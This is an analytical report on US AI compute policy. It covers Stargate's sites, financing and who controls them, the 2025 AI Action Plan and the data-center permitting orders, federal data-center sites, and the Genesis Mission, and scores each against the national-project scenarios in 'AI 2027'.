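Abilene is the only site known to be running. Its first building started up around September 2025, its second in December, and two more by about late May 2026. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. That is about 0.9 gigawatts of total power, or a tenth of the seven sites' planned capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were operating by November 1, which would give Abilene about a million H100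 equivalents and raise the share of planned capacity in operation to about an eighth.

The November date is uncertain. In satellite images from March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that it would need the same seven months to finish. But Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's start from April to late May, and the same reasoning now puts Building 8 in late November. An earlier estimate was further off. On April 17 Epoch AI credited Abilene with 0.6 gigawatts. Its *Changelog* explains that it cut the figure to about 0.3 five days later because of a post by Oracle. Satellites can show chillers and parked cars, but not whether the chips inside are working. Buildings can also fail after they open. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites a report by The Information that power and cooling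 problems took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter.

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, but OpenAI and Oracle dropped the expansion in March 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, drawing on Bloomberg, mentions financing difficulties and delays in getting power. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the neighboring 900-megawatt site.

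The replacements are much larger and due much later. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was planning a 3.2-gigawatt, $30 billion campus in Georgia. The price probably excludes most of the chips, since a gigawatt of IT power at Abilene cost about $38 billion with chips included. In August OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of IT power at PORTS-Pike, the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. *Openai eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (The News International, 2026) cites a report by The Information that building the campus could cost at least $500 billion. That would be as much as the whole original program. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and construction runs through 2032, according to a statement from OpenAI (2026) that doesn't use the Stargate name.

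OpenAI's American plans total roughly 22 gigawatts if the Ohio and Georgia campuses are counted, and about one gigawatt of that is running. OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for projects abroad, beginning in May 2025 with a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building. The $500 billion was for the United States and does not include the projects abroad.

### How large Stargate is beside other private spending

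Stargate's $500 billion, spread evenly over four years, is $125 billion a year, or about an eighth of the world's nearly $1 trillion in AI capital spending for 2026.

The finished part is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost of Abilene's running capacity rose from $7.8 billion at the start of 2026 to $31.2 billion in November. This $23.4 billion increase is between 2 and 3 percent of the year's worldwide total. It is a minimum because it excludes construction at the six other sites. Still, 21 months after the companies promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately, the capacity they had switched on had cost less than a third of that.

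Most of the remaining spending comes from companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build for themselves or their own cloud customers and do not need Stargate to buy chips. The chips Oracle buys for OpenAI count toward both Stargate and Oracle's own capital budget, which Particle News, a news aggregator, puts at roughly $50 billion. A government that took over every Stargate site would control one laboratory's main source of future compute, but most American AI hardware would stay with its current owners.

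### Who pays

OpenAI mostly rents its data centers. In Ohio, SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. OpenAI expects to cover the rent with revenue and money raised from investors. At the older sites, a developer puts up the buildings, and Oracle or SoftBank supplies the hardware. Debt funds much of the construction. For the Michigan site, Particle News reports a $16 billion financing, of which Bank of America sold about $14 billion as bonds.

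Equity is a smaller source of funding. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and the investment firm Ares added $800 million in preferred shares. The builders' ability to repay their debts therefore depends on OpenAI's ability to pay rent for decades. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, SB Energy names being "substantially dependent on OpenAI" as a risk, SiliconANGLE reports.

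A federal guarantee would have solved this problem for the lenders. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar withdrew the word, and Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. No guarantee resulted, but the dispute showed that the company at the center of Stargate had looked for one and that the White House had refused even though its own reputation was tied to the project.

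Nine months later, Nvidia provided the backstop. If OpenAI abandons the Ohio lease, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell, Nvidia will reportedly make up the difference in value, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia may extend it to another 3.78 gigawatts, and if it declines, OpenAI must find a different guarantor. Nvidia is also buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares. It has an obvious reason to take the risk, because the campus will use only Nvidia's AI chips.

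Later borrowing also looks private. In December 2026, CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens with SB Energy for another data center that OpenAI would lease. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is accurate, the lenders were not relying on a federal guarantee, because guaranteed debt would carry a much lower rate.

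The government is more than a helper in one part of the Ohio campus, its power supply. The electricity is to come largely from a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant on neighboring land, and Latitude Media reports that the US government will own the plant. The Department of Energy (2026) puts Japan's funding for the plant at $33.3 billion, part of the up to $550 billion Japan pledged for American projects under a trade agreement in return for lower tariffs.

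Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* describes how the arrangement between the United States and Japan works. A committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president alone chooses among them. For each chosen project, the United States sets up a company it controls, and Japan decides whether to fund the project, usually through loans from public lenders. If Japan refuses, the president can raise tariffs on Japan. The two governments split the cash flow evenly until Japan has recovered its money with interest, after which the United States keeps 90 percent.

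Companies and their investors are therefore paying for the chips and data centers, and a foreign government is paying for the largest power plant. The Energy Department leases part of the Ohio land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has promised to pay for new transmission lines and faster cleanup of the old plant. These terms give the federal government property and future income, but it owns none of the chips or models.

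### Who could stop or redirect it

Presidential sponsorship could matter more than the accounts suggest. A company that depends on the president's goodwill for land, power and permits might do what he asks even if no contract requires it. Looking at who has stopped or redirected parts of Stargate, and who could do so next, is one way to check this.

The Abilene expansion is the clearest case of private control. OpenAI and Oracle gave up a site in the president's showcase project for commercial reasons, and the developer found a new customer in Microsoft, which has its own AI models. If Stargate had been a national project, it would have kept the capacity or an official would have reassigned it. Private financiers have similar power over later projects. SB Energy would struggle to borrow for the Ohio site at a tolerable rate without credit support from Nvidia or a replacement.

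States and towns can also block or delay data centers. Lordstown has banned future ones. Texas stopped approving permits for data centers' gas plants for two months in the fall of 2026 and waited until November to permit the 2,582 megawatts of gas engines that will power the Shackelford County campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all data center permits, although she has said she can't stop projects that already have theirs. If Stargate were under federal command, a Texas permit office probably could not have delayed the Shackelford campus, Stargate's second-largest site.

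The federal government has the most leverage in Ohio, where it is the landlord and will own the power supply. An administration that wanted to punish OpenAI could delay the campus for years, but that is a power to block, which a regulator has over any pipeline. Joint direction would require something like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. The terms that OpenAI, SB Energy and the Energy Department have published for Ohio don't give any official a vote on what OpenAI trains or releases, or reserve computing time for the government. If the government later made electricity conditional on either, the Ohio campus would move up the scale, and the change would first appear in the lease and the power contract.

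Stargate pools capital from several companies, but it doesn't merge rival laboratories' existing compute or research. Oracle and SoftBank buy new chips for OpenAI, while Google, Anthropic and Meta keep their own. This can still raise OpenAI's share of American compute without any government order, as Dean expected. The companies have announced no security clearances or limits on publication as conditions of taking part.

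Stargate therefore scores as facilitation. Private companies pay for, own and control the data centers, and the federal government contributes land, permits and, in Ohio, a power plant. OpenAI intends to use the sites both for training and for serving its products and hasn't published how it will divide them, but the score is the same for the whole program as for its frontier part alone. The private part of the program reached the "operating" stage at Abilene in September 2025. The Ohio power plant is the only piece that the US government is to own. A project has been selected and Japanese money pledged, but the plant isn't yet producing electricity to sell.

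## The US AI Action Plan and the data-center permitting orders

In April 2025, the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for AI data centers, including the former uranium plant in Ohio where OpenAI plans its largest campus. The White House set out wider policy on July 23, 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan, a nonbinding document that covers most areas of AI policy. The same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on data-center permits. The order binds federal agencies but deals only with construction.

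### What the Action Plan recommends

The US AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers cutting regulation, funding research and getting companies and agencies to use AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, the power grid, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third, on diplomacy and security, includes exporting American AI to allies, tightening controls on chip exports and testing frontier models for national security risks.

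The officials who signed the plan call its contents "policy recommendations", and every list of measures is headed "Recommended Policy Actions". An agency or the president still has to turn even the items that sound compulsory into a rule, an order or a condition of funding. One such item would "mandate" that federal agencies give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models. Another would require federally funded research institutions to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen their orders and customers. On the four stages used here, the plan as a whole is therefore only "announced". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, lists it as "enacted", which is misleading for scoring.

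The plan's recommendations on compute would mostly widen access. Startups and academics who need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts with the big cloud companies. The White House wants a financial market for compute, with spot and forward trading like that in commodities, so that smaller buyers can get what they need. The plan also recommends that technology companies share computing, models and data with researchers through a public program, the National AI Research Resource. In the scenarios, governments instead gather compute in one project.

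One recommendation is closer to what the scenarios describe. The Defense Department would sign agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure to guarantee itself priority access in a national emergency. Reserving capacity this way would count as joint direction. The plan doesn't specify an amount of compute, set a deadline, or define the emergency. It also relies on agreements, whereas in *AI 2027* the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act.

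The plan recommends keeping power plants from closing early, getting more out of existing power lines and quickly connecting reliable new sources, including geothermal and nuclear plants. It also suggests that large users could manage their consumption when the grid is under strain.

In a short passage on laboratory security, the plan recommends that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work with leading AI developers to protect them against hackers and disloyal insiders. It doesn't recommend security clearances for the developers' staff. It also calls for new standards for high-security data centers able to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, but these standards are for AI that the military and intelligence agencies use, so a company training its next model in an ordinary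 data center would not have to meet them.

The plan contains no proposal for a national AGI project. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, in language as urgent as anything in the scenarios, but the government's job is to create conditions for private companies to innovate. Under the plan, whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer".

### Which projects qualify under Executive Order 14318

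The order turned several of the plan's infrastructure recommendations into instructions on the day the plan came out. Published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), it defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI, about a twelfth of the power planned for Stargate's site in Abilene. The order also covers what it calls component projects, such as power lines, gas pipelines, power plants and chip factories. Its list of power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal but not wind or solar.

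A project of either kind qualifies if it meets any one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every facility that meets the order's definition of a data center adds more than 100 megawatts of load, so it qualifies on size alone and doesn't also need to meet the $500 million investment test. The investment test matters for component projects, such as a transmission line that adds no load. The last test gives four cabinet members wide discretion over components, although on a strict reading they can't use it to qualify a data center below 100 megawatts.

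### Shorter reviews, federal land and financial support

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they take major actions, which can include issuing a permit or a lease. An agency can skip the detailed study if the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Trump's order gave agencies 10 days to identify existing exclusions that could help qualifying projects, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with the agencies on new ones.

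The order also limits when federal money triggers a review. Agencies must presume that federal assistance covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government substantial control, and assistance without such control isn't a major federal action. A $4.9 billion federal loan for a $10 billion data center would not by itself normally require a NEPA review, though a federal permit or lease for the same project still might.

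Other provisions shorten or combine later steps:

- **Scheduling.** Under a 2015 law known as FAST-41, a federal council coordinates the agencies that review a project and posts their timetable on a public dashboard. The council's director may add qualifying projects and must help eligible ones move into the full program.
- **Endangered species.** Agencies consult once about common types of construction over the next 10 years, where they might otherwise have repeated the same consultation for each project.
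- **Water.** The Army had 180 days to review whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work that affects rivers and wetlands.
- **Pollution rules.** The Environmental Protection Agency is to change air, water and toxic-waste rules to speed up permits, and to identify contaminated sites that builders could reuse.

The order requires the Interior and Energy departments to offer authorizations for suitable federal sites after consulting industry. It also directs the Defense Department to lease land on military bases competitively, but only when the secretary considers it necessary or desirable.

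The Commerce Department must also launch an initiative to support qualifying projects financially. *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House fact sheet, lists this instruction first. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces. The order sets no amount or deadline. The administration listed loan guarantees as an option four months before David Sacks, one of the plan's signatories, ruled out a federal bailout in the dispute over OpenAI's "backstop". If the government used an offtake agreement to buy computing time, the measure would count as purchase rather than facilitation.

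The order applies only as far as existing law and appropriations allow, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. It imposes no duties on AI companies.

### The conditions that Trump removed

Order 14318 also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. Biden also wanted private companies to build data centers on federal land, but he asked for much more in return. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), as his order was titled, was specifically about data centers that could train frontier models.

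The order set a fast timetable. The Defense and Energy departments were each to identify at least three sites by February 28, 2025, invite proposals by March 31 and announce winners by June 30. The leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned at the site, and officials were to weigh the quality of those plans when choosing winners.

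The companies had to own the data centers and pay all the costs, including a fair market price for the land. They also had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour. The leases also required companies to meet federal security standards for protecting model weights and to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models developed or run at the site. Companies had to disclose their investors and exclude any that the departments objected to on security grounds. Where procurement law allowed, they had to commit to giving the government access to their models for national security uses, on terms no worse than market rates.

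Biden's order was also meant to prevent market concentration. Officials were to consult the attorney general about how their choices would affect competition, and to consider whether an applicant already had a federal site. Companies were to make computing power they didn't need for frontier training available to startups and small firms.

These conditions didn't let the government approve or stop a training run, so the order didn't amount to joint direction. But they gave officials a formal way to learn about frontier models and some control over who could invest in the sites. The US government had written these terms two years before the White House in *AI 2027* imposes comparable ones on OpenBrain. It then dropped them, so policy moved away from the scenario on this point.

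The departments had discretion over how to apply the conditions, and the order was in force for only six months. The order shows what a federal lease could require, but it does not show which conditions companies would have accepted.

### What happened at the federal sites

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its 16 candidate sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky. Private partners would develop the data centers and their power supply, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands* (2025). A notice from Idaho National Laboratory suggested the department could select those partners by the end of the year.

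The Department of Energy first asked for proposals in Idaho, on September 8. Mondaq (2025) summarizes the terms as long leases for projects that could survive without direct government funding. Applicants could also offer to provide computing resources or power, which gave the government the option to buy them. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025) reports that the solicitations for Oak Ridge and Savannah River followed the same month. The solicitation for Paducah came in November.

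| Site | Request for proposals | Selected developer | Planned data center | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | – | – | Selection planned for December 19, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 2025 | None | – | Department not accepting the proposals, August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 2025 | Amentum | 1,000 MW | Lease negotiations, July 2026 |
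| Paducah, Kentucky | November 2025 | Brookfield | 1,800 MW | Partnership announced in July 2026, final contracts outstanding |

At Savannah River, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, on July 20, 2026, to build about 2 gigawatts of power generation beside the data center, starting with gas and later moving to nuclear. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) says the selection allows Amentum to negotiate a lease but does not grant one.

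The Paducah announcement came nine days later. Brookfield, an investment firm, is to develop and operate the data center, and the energy company NextEra is to build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private. On the same day, NextEra Energy (2026) told investors that the companies and the department still had to negotiate and sign the definitive documents.

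A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that about 30 percent of the $100 billion would pay for the buildings and power equipment and the rest for servers, chips and other hardware, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center* (2026). Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the space. Without a known tenant, it is unclear whether the campus will train frontier models, run chatbots or do ordinary business computing, so its 1,800 megawatts shouldn't yet count as compute for any frontier project.

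The opening date is also unclear. The Energy Department expects construction to finish in 2031, while E&E News' *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* gives 2032 for full construction and puts the computing capacity at about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts. The project's fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub, 2026) lists a start as early as 2028 for the data center and batteries, but no earlier than 2032 for the gas plant. Because batteries only store electricity, any computers running before the gas plant starts would need power from the grid.

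The Department of Energy promoted two possible data-center locations at Oak Ridge in October 2025. By late August 2026, it was not accepting the proposals it had requested and had shifted its focus to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Ohio site was not among the original four but moved ahead of them. Officials and SoftBank's chief executive held a groundbreaking there on March 20, 2026, for a campus planned at 10 gigawatts, according to Newsday (2026).

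Both of the projects selected in July 2026 were therefore still being planned that summer, a year after the department chose its four sites. Even Paducah's earliest date is later than Biden's target of full operation by the end of 2027. Biden's targets might also have slipped, and his clean power requirement could have slowed builders, but removing the conditions did not by itself produce a quick start.

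### What the order can't speed up

Trump's order includes no estimate of how much time it will save and no target for the length of a review. Measuring its effect would require comparing review times for qualifying projects with those for similar projects before July 2025, and separating the order's influence from that of changes the administration had already made to NEPA rules. Permitting time would also be an incomplete measure, because a project that gets its permit a year earlier may open no sooner if it still has to wait for turbines or a grid connection.

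At Paducah, the department took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to go from inviting offers to announcing the developers. It then expected construction to last until 2031. A faster environmental review could let construction start sooner, but building takes up most of the remaining time.

The order treats transmission lines and substations as component projects that can get faster permits, but it doesn't direct anyone to find spare grid capacity or connect data centers sooner. For federal sites, Biden's order required grid operators to report unused connection capacity. It also directed the Energy Department to list the best underused connection points and work with grid operators on upgrades that would allow service by the end of 2027. Those requirements ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, and the Action Plan's nonbinding grid recommendations don't replace them.

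States keep their own powers over electricity and many permits. At Paducah, the Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the agreement under which a regional cooperative will supply power, even though the data center will stand on federal land. Texas halted permits for data centers' gas plants for two months while Trump's order was in force, and the order gave federal agencies no power to issue those permits themselves. The Action Plan suggests pressuring states with burdensome AI regulations by limiting their AI-related federal funding. This proposal is aimed at laws on AI itself, and a state worried mainly about its grid or its air may not care much about losing research grants.

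Courts are another constraint. An executive order can't amend NEPA or the Clean Air Act, so an agency that uses a new exclusion or a looser pollution rule must still show that the statute allows it. Opponents can sue if they think it doesn't, and a project that relied on the exclusion or rule could then lose some of the time it saved.

### Scoring the plan, the orders and the sites

| Measure | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Pooling | Restrictions | Stage | Position |
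|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Mostly companies | Companies | Companies | None | Voluntary security cooperation | Announced | Facilitation |
| Emergency access to compute (in the plan) | Not stated | Companies | Companies, with military priority in an emergency | Reserved capacity | Not stated | Announced | Joint direction, if signed |
| Executive Order 14141 | Companies | Companies | Companies, subject to security terms | None | Model evaluations, protected weights, investor limits | Ordered, then revoked | Facilitation with strong conditions |
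| Executive Order 14318 | Companies, with possible federal support | Companies | Companies | None | Ordinary law | Ordered | Facilitation |
| Savannah River and Paducah | Companies | Companies, on federal land | Companies | None | None announced | Announced | Facilitation |

Facilitation is the right score for what the government has done so far, but it arguably understates what the government could do next. As the landlord, the government can set lease terms. Biden's order shows that officials and lawyers had already worked out how to attach model evaluations, security rules and government access to a federal lease, and Trump's order does not forbid similar terms in the leases now under negotiation. A later president could also restore the conditions for new sites by signing another order.

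The plans for Ohio, Paducah and Savannah River add up to 12.8 gigawatts of power, more than the roughly 9 gigawatts planned for the seven earlier Stargate sites. If all three are completed, the federal government will be the landlord for a substantial part of American AI computing in the 2030s.

This leverage has limits. It is strongest before the parties sign, because a long lease binds the government as well as the tenant. A developer that dislikes the terms can build on private land, as most do. At Paducah, unlike in Ohio, the government will own the land but not the power plant, and its direct partner, Brookfield, is a property developer and not an AI laboratory. Officials who wanted to influence a training run there would have to work through Brookfield's contract with a tenant it hadn't yet announced.

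The timing also weakens the view that these sites prepare for a national project. The scenarios place central direction between 2026 and 2028, but the earliest published date for any computing at Paducah is 2028. A government that wanted to take charge of frontier AI by then would have to use data centers that were already running, nearly all of which are on land it doesn't own.

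## The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, directing the Energy Department to combine the supercomputers at its 17 national laboratories with federal scientific data in a single AI platform. The order calls this effort the Genesis Mission and compares it to the Manhattan Project. It is the closest US measure since January 2025 to a state-run AI platform, so it is the natural place to look for the beginnings of a national project.

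### What the order sets up

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the energy secretary responsible for building and running the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is meant to give researchers access to laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing, federal and private datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, would link these parts.

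In *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), the White House describes the platform as "closed-loop". A team looking for a new alloy, for example, could train a model on decades of laboratory measurements. An agent would use the model to pick promising mixtures, a robotic laboratory would make and test them, and the results would go into the data for the next round.

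Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, in charge of the mission, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The executive order gives none of them authority over private AI companies.

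The order lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. The Energy Department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order calls for faster AI development and wider use of AI but never mentions AGI. Gil has complained that people focus too much on the AI. "It's AI for something", he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, meaning science and engineering.

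### What the department delivered by each deadline

| Deadline | Required by the order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | Send the science adviser at least 20 national challenges | Department published 26 challenges on February 12 |
| 90 days (February 22) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | The order didn't require publication |
| 120 days (March 24) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data | Hundreds of datasets prepared by November |
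| 240 days (July 22) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | $30 million for four robotics testbeds, announced in October |
| 270 days (August 21) | Seek to demonstrate an initial working platform for at least one challenge | Access promised to research teams in July, platform unveiled within the first year |
| One year (November 24) | Report to the president on progress | The order didn't require publication |

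The department may have met the first deadline. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) gives the date the department published the list, but the order only required it to send the list to Kratsios, who then had 30 days to expand it. By July, the list had grown to 33 challenges.

Whether the platform met its final deadline is harder to judge, partly because the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and only if appropriations allowed. On July 22, a month before the deadline, the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) promised the winning research teams access to the platform, including agent software, companies' AI models and laboratory computers. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* counts the unveiling of the platform among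 the first year's achievements. Some version of the platform clearly existed, but giving researchers access doesn't show that it speeds up work on one of the challenges.

Lux, the program's first supercomputer, was late. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee wanted it running by July 2026, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, but scientific users didn't get access until November 16. Gil told FedScoop in November that making old datasets usable for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". The department's $30 million for robotics, announced in *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026), runs over three years, so those testbeds are still at an early stage.

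### Who pays

The Department of Energy's first Genesis Mission awards, in December 2025, totaled over $320 million. The money came from that year's tax law and other department appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported that most of it went to national laboratories. The department then offered another $293 million in an open competition and selected 278 projects in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply.

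In October the department added 12 second-phase awards worth $159 million and six first-phase awards. These brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Even if these three sums don't overlap, they total less than $800 million.

Congress has been reluctant to provide much more. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but FedScoop reports that both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's November draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. A stopgap law kept the department at 2026 funding levels until December 11. Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

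Other agencies have promised more than the Energy Department has awarded. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) puts their combined commitments at over $5 billion. The Defense Department expected to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. The National Science Foundation announced over $400 million for 20 test beds. Some of this may be money agencies would have spent anyway, since the order calls for them to align their existing AI programs with the mission.

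Companies and other partners had pledged $2.5 billion by November, up from the $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) reported in July. Much of this is computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for use. The companies set the prices used to value these pledges. At face value, the agencies' and partners' pledges total about $7.5 billion, less than 1 percent of the world's AI capital spending in 2026 alone.

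### Which companies joined

On December 18, 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Oracle, Nvidia and AMD. Of the five American developers in Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, only Meta is not on the list.

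The organizations signed memorandums of understanding, which record an intention to work together. Some already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information. The department wants the results to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one company's technology. A government choosing a national champion would have little reason to ask for that. FedScoop reports that about 70 organizations had joined the program's consortium by November 2026.

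So far, the companies supply tools. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* describes a November event where a Google representative offered laboratory scientists help with Google systems, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Research teams usually own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

### How much computing power it has

Lux, the first machine built for the mission, has slightly more than 4,000 AMD MI355X chips. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives its peak speed as 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion operations a second, in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 peaks at about 0.002 exaflops in the same arithmetic, so Lux equals about 10,000 H100e. AMD gets half of Lux's time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), which leaves about 5,000 H100e for Genesis.

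Lux would be half a percent of the size of China's Centralized Development Zone in *AI 2027*, which has 2 million H100e in February 2027. Lux is also about a hundredth of the size of OpenAI's data center in Abilene.

The laboratories' older supercomputers are bigger but less suited to AI. The Top500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed in high-precision arithmetic, which matters for simulating physics. On the November 2026 list, El Capitan in California is about eight times as fast as Lux, Frontier in Tennessee is about six times as fast, and Aurora in Illinois ranks just below Frontier. If all three kept the same lead over Lux in 8-bit arithmetic, they would total about 200,000 H100e. The true figure is lower because the older machines, unlike Lux, were not designed mainly for low-precision arithmetic. Even by this generous estimate, the department's leading machines have a tenth of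 the fictional zone's compute. They are also spread across three states, and much of their time goes to ordinary simulation.

Larger systems are coming. The NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, plans two Nvidia-based supercomputers at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026), which should be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, 2026). Another Oak Ridge machine, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028.

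Argonne National Laboratory has the most ambitious plan, a Genesis center with 100,000 chips. If those chips were as fast as the ones in Lux, the center would have about 250,000 H100e. If they were ten times as fast as an H100, it would have a million H100e, only half of what *AI 2027* gives the Chinese zone in early 2027. But in July 2026 Argonne was still asking companies how they might help build the center. The first phase needs at least $6 billion. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expects private investors to provide it.

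By a rough calculation, if Lux ran at 40 percent of its peak and did nothing else, it would need about a month to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a frontier training run in late 2026 would be more than 100 times larger and would occupy Lux for about a decade. Lux is useful for training specialized scientific models, but it can't produce a rival to the models that private laboratories sell. Even the faster science that Gil promises will only be possible with access to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

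### The Manhattan Project comparison

In November 2024, a year before the order, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It asked Congress to establish and fund the program and to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the AI industry's supplies a DX rating, the same high priority as OpenBrain's contract in *AI 2027*. These measures would have been a real step toward the national project in the scenarios, though the commission didn't ask for the laboratories to merge.

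Energy officials then applied the Manhattan Project comparison more widely. In April 2025, when the department offered federal land to private data-center builders, Wright called the AI race "the next Manhattan project". The Genesis order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and at the launch Wright also compared it to the Apollo program. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that members of the administration were comparing Genesis to both projects in scale. A claim about scale is stronger than the order's claim about urgency and ambition, and easier to check.

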